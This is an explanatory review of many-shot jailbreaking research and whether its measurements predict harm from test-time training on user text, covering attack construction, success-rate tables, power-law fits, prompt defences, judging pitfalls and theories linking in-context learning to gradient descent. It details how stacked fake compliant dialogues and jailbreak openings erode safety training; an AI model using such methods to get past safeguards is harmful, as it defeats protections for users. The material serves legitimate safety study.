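# Many-shot jailbreaking as a predictor of harm from test-time training on long contexts

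## What are many-shot jailbreaking and test-time training?

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on AI chatbots. The attacker writes a long prompt containing tens to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real harmful request at the end. Test-time training briefly trains a model on text it has just received to make it better at the current task, which changes the model itself. Both start from text that a user supplies, so the exchanges that work as an attack prompt could also become training material. Researchers have measured the attack in some detail since 2024, but they know much less about what happens when a model trains on such text. It would be useful if the attack measurements could also predict the effects of training.

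### Weights, tokens and shots

Given a text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes a reply one token at a time, choosing each according to these probabilities and then computing new ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Even a small model has about a billion weights.

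The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) put the usual window at about 4,000 tokens in early 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more. This growth made many-shot jailbreaking practical.

Before releasing a model that has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) names the two usual methods, supervised fine-tuning on safety examples and training on preferences between replies, and says both aim to raise the probability of a refusal. Because they only raise that probability, a safety-trained model still gives the harmful reply some probability, usually a tiny one, which an attacker tries to increase.

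One way to do so uses in-context learning, an ability that models already have. A model shown a few English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, will usually reply in French, although its weights are unchanged. Each example in the prompt, an input together with its output, is called a shot. In many-shot jailbreaking, the input is a harmful request and the output is a compliant reply. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, shuffled hundreds of such pairs, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target request and sent everything as a single query. The attack failed completely on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. Its difficulty followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of shots reduced the difficulty by roughly the same proportion.

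### What a gradient step does

Training a language model reduces its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a text. The loss is normally the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and about 3.0 if it was 5%. Anil and colleagues used the same quantity to measure many-shot jailbreaking, because it shows progress even while the harmful reply is too rare to appear in samples. Training a model on the harmful replies would therefore reduce the same quantity that they used to measure the attack.

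Suppose a toy model has a single weight $w$ and can answer a harmful request only by complying or refusing. It complies with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and safety training has left $w$ at −3. The model then complies 4.7% of the time, and the compliant reply has a loss of 3.05.

Now train it on one example of compliance. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ rises, here −0.95; the minus sign means that a higher $w$ gives a lower loss. A gradient step moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the gradient times a number that the trainer chooses, the learning rate:

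$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

At a learning rate of 1, the weight moves to −2.05, the probability of complying rises to 11.4% and the loss falls to 2.17. Two more steps on the same example bring the probability to 40%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would have raised the probability to only 5.2%. In a real model, a step updates millions or billions of weights at once, each with its own gradient.

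Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and is awkward to undo. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, LoRA might add the product of a 1,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 1,000 matrix, so training changes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. In the toy model, $w$ would stay at −3, the training step would move an added number $a$ from 0 to 0.95, and the probability would depend on $w + a$. Deleting $a$ would restore the original model.

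In the same toy model, suppose the shots in a prompt add an amount $c$ to the score while they are in context. If $c$ is 0.95, the model complies 11.4% of the time, exactly as it does after the gradient step, and the replies alone would not distinguish the two cases. Clearing the prompt removes $c$, but $a$ stays until someone removes it. The toy model assumes that shots and gradient steps change the same score. Whether they do in a real model has to be tested.

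### Kinds of test-time training

Models are ordinarily deployed with fixed weights, an approach that *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls "train then deploy". Test-time training instead updates the weights while the model is in use. The literature on it is growing quickly, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers, many under the older name of test-time adaptation. Reading a prompt does not by itself count as test-time training. A model stores intermediate results as it reads, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes these caches from test-time learning because they arise in any normal use and no feedback drives changes to them.

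The most direct method is to fine-tune the model before it answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained temporary LoRA weights on each puzzle's solved examples for a small number of gradient steps before the model answered. Accuracy on 80 visual puzzles from a hard reasoning benchmark rose from 5% to 29%. If the user supplies no examples, the model can train on the prompt itself by predicting its tokens.

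Other designs build the updating into the architecture. As the model reads a text, it keeps changing part of its weights, called the fast weights, which serve as its memory of what it has read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) updates the fast weights using next-token prediction, the same objective that trained the model originally.

Reinforcement learning at test time trains the model on its own answers. The model generates many answers to a question, a rule scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring answers more probable. *TTRL* (2025) scores by majority vote, giving an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful prompt would therefore change the weights indirectly, through the model's answers, whereas fine-tuning on the prompt would train the model to reproduce the harmful text itself.

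### The same dialogues, read or trained on

A model can use a set of harmful dialogues in two ways when it answers a new harmful request. It can read them as a prompt, with its weights unchanged, or it can train on them first and then answer without them in the prompt. Fine-tuning before answering often combines the two, so the model trains on the examples and also sees them in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues studied test-time training on top of in-context learning in this way. The question is what we can infer from many-shot results, which all come from reading, about the cases that involve training.

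Comparing them requires a measure of harm, such as the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, rates as harmful compliance. ASR@10 is the share of requests for which at least one of ten sampled responses gets that rating. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, report both for 50 harmful requests with ten responses each. They prefer ASR@10 because a single harmful response is a safety failure.

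The two rates can differ a lot, and the gap shows how harmful responses are spread across requests. After two LoRA steps on five harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 14.4% and an ASR@10 of 28%. If every request had carried the same 14.4% risk per response, about 79% of requests would have produced at least one harmful response in ten tries. Instead, the harmful responses were concentrated in roughly a quarter of the requests, and the model complied with those about half the time.

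Both rates depend on the judge. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 garbled or repetitive outputs from models overtrained on a few examples, and a standard judge rated all 50 harmful, though none contained anything useful. They therefore count a response only if it is both coherent and harmful. This filter matters more for test-time training than for prompt attacks, because training can make a model incoherent and reading a prompt rarely does.

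There are three answers that an experiment might return, and they do not exclude one another.

Test-time training would *amplify* the attack if training on the dialogues, whether or not they stay in context, produced more harm than placing them in context without training. Measuring this requires testing both conditions with the same model, dialogues and requests. It also requires a control in which the model trains on something other than compliant examples, since gradient steps alone can loosen safety training and that effect would otherwise be attributed to the dialogues. When Antonelli and colleagues trained models on only the bare request, average ASR@10 across seven models rose from 4% to 17%, using the most damaging number of steps for each model.

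The effect would *persist* if it continued after the dialogues left the context window. A model that reads the dialogues without updating its weights retains nothing from them at that point. To test an updated model, researchers can make the harmful requests in a fresh conversation, repeat them after the model has processed unrelated text, and compare the results with those of the untouched model. Persistence depends largely on whether test-time updates are discarded after a response, which is called a weight reset. Antonelli and colleagues treat a reset as standard practice, but Niu and colleagues describe a family of continual methods that deliberately keep their updates so that later answers can benefit. Even where a reset is the policy, it has to work, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls for continuous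 checks that the original weights have been restored, so that changes from one use do not carry over to the next.

Finally, test-time training might *weaken* the attack. A few small steps may hardly move the weights, as with the toy model's step to 5.2%. Compressing the context into weights also loses detail. Tandon and colleagues describe compression as keeping the important information and leaving out much of the rest, which might include the harmful pattern. The test for weakening uses the same comparison as the test for amplification, with the opposite result expected. It also needs a check of ordinary ability, because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence will have a low attack success rate, which isn't evidence of safety.

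An update could well weaken the attack but make it persist. A small rise in harmful compliance that affects every later user may matter more than a large rise that ends with the conversation.

### What "predict" could mean

The strongest version of the claim is that many-shot results predict harm from updates because the two follow the same curve. The negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply would then fall with the same exponent whether shots accumulate in the prompt or the model trains on more examples. A developer could run the prompt attack, fit the curve and use it to estimate the harm from an update. But the prompt attack has one variable, the number of shots, while training has at least three: the number of examples, the number of steps taken on them and the learning rate. The toy model went from 4.7% to 40% through repeated training on a single example. Anyone who claims the curves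 are the same has to specify which training variable corresponds to the shot count, and has to measure log-likelihood after updates as well as success rates.

Prediction could also mean that both procedures rank models in the same order, even if the numbers differ. The models that fail after the fewest shots would also fail after the lightest training. Testing this requires putting a fair number of models through both procedures. It also requires a defensible way to equate training across models of different sizes, since a learning rate that is mild for one model can ruin another. A reliable ranking would help a provider choose which model to offer with test-time training.

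In the least ambitious sense of prediction, a successful many-shot prompt is only a warning that its content is dangerous and should be kept out of any update. This is a claim about texts, not about curves or models, and a developer could act on it now by screening text before training on it. However, the screen could miss harmful texts that fail as prompts. The five-shot prompts that Claude 2.0 refused would pass it, and if a model trained on them became compliant anyway, a text's failure as a prompt would be no evidence that it is safe to train on.

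## How does attack success grow with the number of harmful examples in a prompt?

Most of the measurements come from experiments that Anil and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. They attacked models from 2023, so their success rates are out of date. But the shape of the curve relating attack success to the number of examples might carry over to test-time training, as might how it changed when they varied the prompt, the model or the safety training.

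### The experiments

The examples came from a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote about 10,000 harmful questions, in categories drawn from AI providers' usage policies, and compliant answers to them. The researchers checked 200 questions from each category by hand. To score the attack, they gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it sort replies into refusals and potentially harmful responses. Claude 2.0 agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

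The experiments also included two other tasks. In one, the model answered yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the other, users asked harmless questions, and the assistant in the examples replied with insults.

On the malicious requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses at these rates:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
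|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The table for malicious requests stops at 205 shots, where the attack still failed on most violent requests, so the claim by Anil and colleagues that it works consistently at 256 shots is generous for this task. The claim fits the other two tasks better. The insult rate passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256, and the personality questions drew the undesirable answer almost every time beyond 128 shots. The number of shots an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants.

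The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau. That holds for three of the four categories, where attack success rose by 10 to 21 percentage points from 128 to 205 shots. For discriminatory requests, it rose by only 3 points. All the rates are multiples of 1/256, so that rise was apparently eight more harmful responses out of 256. Without error bars, it could be noise or the start of a plateau.

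The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and Mistral 7B. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough for all of them. A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark HarmBench. With 128 shots, the success rate was 31%, against 2% for the best earlier attack on that model. This is the closest the paper comes to a replication, though the group had the same employer as the rest of the team and attacked a model used in the original experiments.

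### The power law

Anil and colleagues fitted their results with this equation:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of prepared harmful answers, the same loss as in the toy model, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). On the right, $n$ is the number of shots. $K$ is the floor that the loss approaches as $n$ grows, and the intercept $C$ is how far the loss is above that floor at one shot. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls as shots are added. When $K$ is 0, the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a plot with logarithmic axes.

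Take an invented case with $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, and then double $C$:

| Shots | Loss with C = 8 | Loss with C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the loss. If the harmful reply were a single fixed word, a loss of 8 would give it a probability of 0.03%, and a loss of 0.5 would give it 61%. If $C$ doubles, 256 shots reduce the loss only to 1, and the attacker needs four times as many shots, 1,024, to reach 0.5.

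Multiplying $C$ by $r$ multiplies the required shots by $r^{1/\alpha}$. At an exponent of 0.25, doubling $C$ would multiply the required shots by 16, and even the original $C = 8$ would take 65,536 shots to reach a loss of 0.5. At an exponent of 0, adding examples would have no effect. A floor of $K = 2$ would cap the probability of the one-word reply at 13.5%, however long the prompt.

So a defence that raises $C$ delays the attack, and one that lowers $\alpha$ to near 0 or raises $K$ can stop it. Anil and colleagues accept that a delay might be enough for a model with a fixed context window, since the attacker may not be able to fit enough examples in the prompt.

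In the equation, $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite at zero shots, but the researchers describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the attack is to succeed with no examples. In an appendix they try a bounded version, $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$, which equals $C + K$ at zero shots and behaves like the ordinary power law once $n$ is much larger than the constant $n_c$. It fits the psychopathy questions well even at low shot counts, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter may be the reason.

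The researchers also found power laws on harmless tasks. When they gave the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its fine-tuning, more examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, its loss on the correct answers fell along power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples. One proposed explanation for the power laws is that learning from examples in a prompt resembles gradient descent. If correct, this explanation would bear directly on test-time training.

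### Why the loss is not the attack success rate

Undoing the logarithm turns the loss into a success rate for the one-word reply above, but not for real attacks, partly because the law describes an average of logarithms. Suppose a model complies with one request 99% of the time and with another 0.01% of the time. The average loss is 4.6 and the attack success rate is about 50%. If the model instead complies with both requests 1% of the time, the average loss is still 4.6, but the attack success rate is 1%.

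The wording of the answer matters even more. The loss sums the negative log-probability of every token in one prepared answer, but a harmful answer to the same question could be written in countless other ways. On the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues plot losses of roughly 400 to 560 nats for Claude 2.0. A loss of 400 nats means that the model would produce that exact text with a probability of about $10^{-174}$. Yet Claude 2.0, answering in its own words, complied with about a third of deceptive requests at 64 shots.

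The loss on a long answer has two parts, one for complying at all and one for the particular wording once the model complies. For deceptive requests, compliance rose from 0.4% at one shot to 37% at 64, which accounts for a drop of about 4.5 nats, while the plotted losses appear to fall by tens of nats. This comparison is rough, because requests that the model almost never answered at first could add more to an average of logarithms. Still, much of the fall probably came from wording. The examples and the scored answers came from the same helpful-only model, so each shot also taught Claude 2.0 what that model's answers look like.

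If the loss starts near 500 nats and falls by tens of nats, the exponent is also small, below 0.1 if $K$ is 0. The invented value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy but is far too steep for answers of this length. On the psychopathy questions, by contrast, the loss fell by orders of magnitude. The loss tracks compliance closely there because a yes-or-no reply leaves almost no choice of wording.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that on a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the loss on harmful answers fell steadily as they added shots, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They conclude that the loss is a poor measure of attack success, and add that it tends to fall with longer contexts anyway. But the loss can fall before any harmful reply appears in samples, so the drop on Llama could also mean that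 the attack was making progress but was still far from succeeding.

Both readings fit the data. Deciding between them would require estimating the probability that the model complies, however it words its answer, for instance from the first few tokens, where refusals and compliant answers usually differ. The same ambiguity applies to test-time training. Gradient steps on harmful dialogues almost inevitably lower the loss on similar text, so a lower loss after an update would not establish that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

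### What moves the intercept and the exponent

**Format.** Looking for repeated user and assistant labels would probably not catch every attack, because the attack also works with other labels. Anil and colleagues swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult task, these changes moved the intercept but left the exponent almost unchanged. If anything, the altered prompts worked better, perhaps because safety training had never covered such formats. Even when unrelated words were used as labels, the model's internal activations for them came to resemble those for the real labels within the first few exchanges.

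Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply, and their exponents were larger. This suggests that the attack gets stronger as models improve. In an appendix, however, the researchers fitted a law to an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, in which the exponent is the same at every size and bigger models differ only in having a lower floor. The law fits a set of factual questions and a set of maths problems accurately, but it fails on the psychopathy questions.

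If model size changes the exponent, large and small models learn from examples at different speeds, but if it changes only the floor, each extra example helps them equally and the gap between them stays constant. The evidence that larger models learn faster is stronger on the harmful tasks, where it matters most, though it comes from one company's models.

The rate of harmful responses rose at all prompt lengths when every example included a known jailbreak that pushes the model to open its answer agreeably. Adding a computer-optimised string of characters helped the attack greatly when the prompt contained no examples, but much less as examples accumulated. An attacker who combines techniques can therefore offset some of what a defender gains by raising $C$.

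Anil and colleagues fitted the curve repeatedly during supervised learning and reinforcement learning, the two usual kinds of safety training. They report in the text that both raise the intercept and do not reduce the exponent, but they write in the caption under the corresponding plots that both "decrease the intercept".

This looks like a slip in terminology, not a conflict in the data. The researchers use "intercept" for the loss at the start of the curve and, in places, for the probability of a harmful reply without examples. Safety training lowers that probability, which raises the loss. The same caption also mentions a reduced zero-shot probability, and the caption to a later plot describes the intercept as going up. With the intercept defined as $C$, safety training raises it.

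Reinforcement learning could also have raised the intercept by making the model's probabilities more extreme across the board, which would raise the loss on many texts without making the model any safer. Rescaling the probabilities to undo this lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it.

One defense is to train the model to answer many-shot prompts harmlessly. The researchers tried this with prompts of up to ten shots. When they tested the model on prompts of up to 30 shots after supervised training, the intercept had risen but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same pattern. Both kinds of training made the model harder to attack with short prompts, but each additional harmful example still helped the attacker about as much as before. Their claim that such training fails at arbitrary prompt lengths is an extrapolation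 from these fairly short prompts, though a reasonable one given how straight the lines are.

After enough supervised training, by contrast, adding harmless exchanges to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, so the exponent for harmless behaviour went to about 0. The model had already learned in training what it could have learned from the examples. The same might happen after test-time training on harmful dialogues, because a model that already complies without examples would have little left to learn from them. Its many-shot curve would be flat, and someone who looked only at the exponent could mistake it for a safe model.

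These are all effects of gradient steps on the many-shot curve, and they are the closest the 2024 experiments come to test-time training. The updates were large, deliberate and aimed at safety, whereas an attacker's updates would be few and aimed at making the model less safe. None of these experiments tested whether the pattern holds in reverse. If it does, a small harmful update would lower $C$ without changing $\alpha$, and an attack that once took hundreds of shots would take far fewer.

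### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also edit the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on 256 harmful questions, with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In-Context Defense places 20 examples of refusals ahead of the user's prompt, and it reduced the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 54%. Cautionary Warning Defense puts a short warning before and after the prompt, reminding the model that the text may be an attempt to trick it. It cut the rate from 61% to 2%.

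The paper's main text attributes these figures to deceptive requests, but the appendix describes questions drawn from every category. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate for deceptive requests in the table above is 73%, while the average over the four categories at 205 shots is 59%, close to the reported 61%.

The weak result for In-Context Defense fits the power law, since its 20 refusals compete with 205 examples of compliance. The researchers point out that a defence that must grow with the attack is impractical. The warning did much better, but they left its effect on ordinary usefulness for later work, and they tested it against their standard attack, not against someone who knew about the warning. It also offers no obvious protection to a model that trains on the user's text, because gradient steps on the harmful dialogues could change the weights even with a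 warning around them. How much the warning would reduce that change is an empirical question.

### Does length do the work, or harmful content?

In these experiments, prompts with more examples were also longer, so attack success may have grown because safety training weakens over long texts of any kind, harmful or not. When a model trains on dialogues and then answers without them in the prompt, the long context is gone. If length was the cause, many-shot results would be almost useless for predicting how the updated model behaves.

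Kim and colleagues found that attack success varied with the length of the context and changed little with the number or topic of the examples. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 harmful requests that their reference models refused when asked directly. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones.

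They then replaced the harmful examples with ordinary harmless questions and answers, which worked as well or better, most clearly on the Llama models. A single example repeated until it filled the context also worked as well as the harmful examples or better. Essays worked better than question-and-answer pairs on Llama 3.1 and the largest Qwen model, and even meaningless dummy text succeeded. They conclude that context length is the main factor and that defences based on spotting harmful content will miss much of the danger.

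However, each of these prompts began with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak, telling the model to drop its restrictions. Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of opening instruction. With an ordinary request to be helpful, the attack succeeded mainly near the maximum length. With a malicious opening, success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, dropped as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit. They used a malicious opening for the rest of the study because it showed all three phases. So the result that harmless text works as well as harmful text comes from prompts that combined the text with a jailbreak instruction. The filler may be helping that instruction succeed rather than causing compliance by itself.

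The attack success curves that Kim and colleagues plotted also dip at some shot counts. Under a power law with a positive exponent, the loss always falls as shots are added, so more shots should always help the attacker. The dips do not refute the law, because it describes loss rather than attack success, but they make it less useful for forecasting how often an attack will succeed at a given length.

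The original experiments suggest that prompt length alone does not explain the attack's success. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, the attack failed after many harmful examples drawn only from the discrimination category, but it worked after examples from a broad mix of other categories.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that a longer prompt can raise attack success even without harmful examples, but the effect depended on the added text and the position of the request. When they put a harmful request at the start of the prompt and followed it with long, harmless text on a related subject, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on 80 HarmBench behaviours rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. Unrelated text of similar length had much less effect. Success was highest with the request at the start of a 20,000-token context, and moving it to the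 end reduced success significantly. In a many-shot prompt the harmful request comes last, where harmless padding helps an attacker least, so this weakness seems different from the one that many-shot jailbreaking exploits.

They also ran many-shot jailbreaking as a comparison, which gives results on somewhat newer models:

| Model | Request alone | Many-shot jailbreaking | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
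| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 58% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Compared with a bare request, many-shot jailbreaking roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers on Llama and Gemini, had no effect on Qwen, and greatly reduced the rate on Mistral. On Gemini, the only large commercial model of the four, harmful examples produced a much higher rate than harmless padding, which prompt length alone cannot explain. On the other three models, padding produced a higher rate than harmful examples.

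The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before Meta's instruction and safety training, may help to reconcile these results. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples made this model more compliant and harmless ones did not, as we would expect if the model were learning from the examples' content. The pattern reversed in the finished model, which was more resistant to harmful examples and more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported using supervised fine-tuning against many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1. There may be two effects, one from learning the content and one from long contexts eroding refusal, and Meta's training may have suppressed only the first. If so, a many-shot test of a well-defended model may mostly measure the effect of length, which has no counterpart in a weight update.

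### Judges and copied examples

Scoring could explain some of the dispute. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, told it that the requests were almost always harmful, and asked it to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected them. They report that the judge was 96% accurate on 500 question-and-answer pairs sampled from harmful-content datasets. Those pairs are well-formed, but a model that has just read 128,000 tokens of dummy text may produce much messier replies. A rambling or irrelevant reply is not a refusal, so a judge with these instructions might well mark it as harmful.

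Shah and colleagues counted replies that didn't refuse separately from replies that carried out the harmful request. On Mistral, longer contexts produced more non-refusals and slightly fewer harmful answers. On Qwen, placing the request a quarter to halfway through the context gave the highest non-refusal rate and the lowest attack success, apparently because the model lost track of what the user had asked. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have shown the opposite trend in both cases.

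Many-shot tests can also overcount successes, because a model that has just read hundreds of harmful answers might copy one of them instead of answering the new request. A judge who checked only whether the reply was fluent and harmful would count it as a success, even though the attacker had supplied the text and gained nothing. The classifier that Anil and colleagues used separates refusals from potentially harmful responses, so a copied answer could pass it, and they describe no check for copying. The risk is probably greatest where one harmful example fills the whole context, as in one of the tests by Kim and colleagues. Their harmless and dummy-text conditions avoid this error because they contain no harmful answers to copy.

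The size of the error depends on how often the model copies an answer from the prompt, which has to be measured, and could be anywhere from negligible to serious. The log-likelihood measure avoids the error by scoring a prepared answer to the new question. For sampled replies, researchers can discard those that closely match an example in the prompt, and they can also use a stricter judge. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates both the willingness to comply and the specific, relevant information in the reply. An answer copied from an unrelated example should score low.

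The same precaution applies after gradient steps. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights on which harmful answers most depended, then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. Some of the replies were structured like harmful content but contained nothing usable. A model trained on a few dialogues could also recite them from its weights, much as it could copy them from a prompt. Antonelli and colleagues count only replies that are coherent and harmful, which would not exclude recited answers because they are both. Comparing the effects of reading harmful examples with those of training on them therefore requires testing replies for relevance in both cases. Otherwise, an apparent amplification might only be better memorisation.

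### How far the law reaches

The newest model in any of these comparisons is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from around the start of 2025, but Shah and colleagues report only one many-shot success rate for it, which is not enough to fit an intercept, an exponent or a floor. All the fitted parameters are for models from 2023 or earlier, mostly from one developer, which kept its code, data and models private. Anyone who wants to predict harm from test-time training would first need to refit the curve on the model in question, using short replies where the loss tracks compliance, with harmless examples of the same length as a control.

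## Is learning from a prompt a form of gradient descent?

If a model learned from the examples in a prompt by the same process as training, we could learn the effect of training on those examples from the many-shot curve. The two processes are identical for one very simple model, and we can show why with a little algebra. Researchers disagree about how much of this holds for a real language model.

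### One gradient step as attention

Most language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the tokens before it, and a feedforward layer processes each token separately. An attention layer gives each token three vectors (lists of numbers), called its query, key and value. To score an earlier token, the layer multiplies the matching entries of that token's key and the current token's query, then adds up the results (a dot product). The output is the sum of the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied by that token's score. Standard models first use a function called softmax to convert the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, but linear attention skips this step.

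Now suppose we want to predict a number $y$ from a vector $x$, using a linear model that computes $w \cdot x$. Given some example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the squared-error loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. If the weights start at zero, the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The updated model's prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

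$$w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if its keys are the $x_i$, its query is $x_q$ and its values are $\eta y_i$.

Take two examples, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with $y_2 = 3$. The weights $(2, 1)$ fit both perfectly, so the right answer for $x_q = (1, 2)$ is 4. At a learning rate of 0.2, one training step moves the weights from zero to $(1.0, 0.6)$, and the model predicts 2.2. The attention layer makes the same prediction without training any weights. The scores of the two examples are 1 and 3, their values are 0.4 and 0.6, and $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$.

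A second step uses the remaining errors, 1.0 and 1.4. It adds 0.2 × (1.0 × 1 + 1.4 × 3) = 1.04 and brings the prediction to 3.24. A second attention layer can do the same if the first layer has replaced each $y_i$ with its remaining error. So a stack of layers can carry out a series of gradient steps by changing the data as it passes through, while the network's weights stay fixed.

### What trained transformers do

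Even if a transformer could do this, training might not produce one that does. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested this by training a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer had the same loss as one well-tuned gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the ones the researchers had derived by hand. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step went wrong in the same way, which is good evidence that the layer was carrying out the same procedure.

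The match was looser in more realistic models. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction to gradient descent to reproduce them. Models with softmax and other standard components still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. The researchers limit their claims to small transformers and simple regression problems.

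Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. According to von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek's team designed a longer chain of layers that performs one gradient step, and showed that trained transformers perform as well as models fitted by gradient descent. But equal performance is weaker evidence than matching weights, and von Oswald and colleagues note that training may not produce this design.

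In both studies, gradient descent operates on a small regression model that exists only in the transformer's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. Test-time training changes the language model's weights. Connecting the two would require showing that reading examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on them.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made that stronger claim about GPT models trained on ordinary text. They compared how a prompt of examples changed the output of each attention layer with how fine-tuning on the same examples changed it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The two changes were more alike than chance would produce.

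### Objections from real models

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and found a flaw in the measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled each layer's output to a standard length before subtracting the starting output, so the starting output did not cancel. As a result, two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 if they were large enough.

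Deutch and colleagues then ran the corrected test on untrained models, which cannot learn from examples. Averaged over five text-classification datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention output was 0.086 for trained models and 0.088 for untrained ones. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores, trained models averaged 0.22 and untrained ones 0.15. Their summary that untrained models score at least as well fits the first measure better than the second. Still, the scores on both measures are low for two processes that are supposed to be equivalent.

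They also identified a structural difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can respond only to what earlier layers computed. In ordinary training, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because the error travels backwards through the whole network. The researchers designed a variant of gradient descent without this backward flow, and it resembled reading more closely, raising the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. Test-time training does not normally use this variant, so the version of gradient descent closest to reading a prompt is less relevant for predicting the harm from an update.

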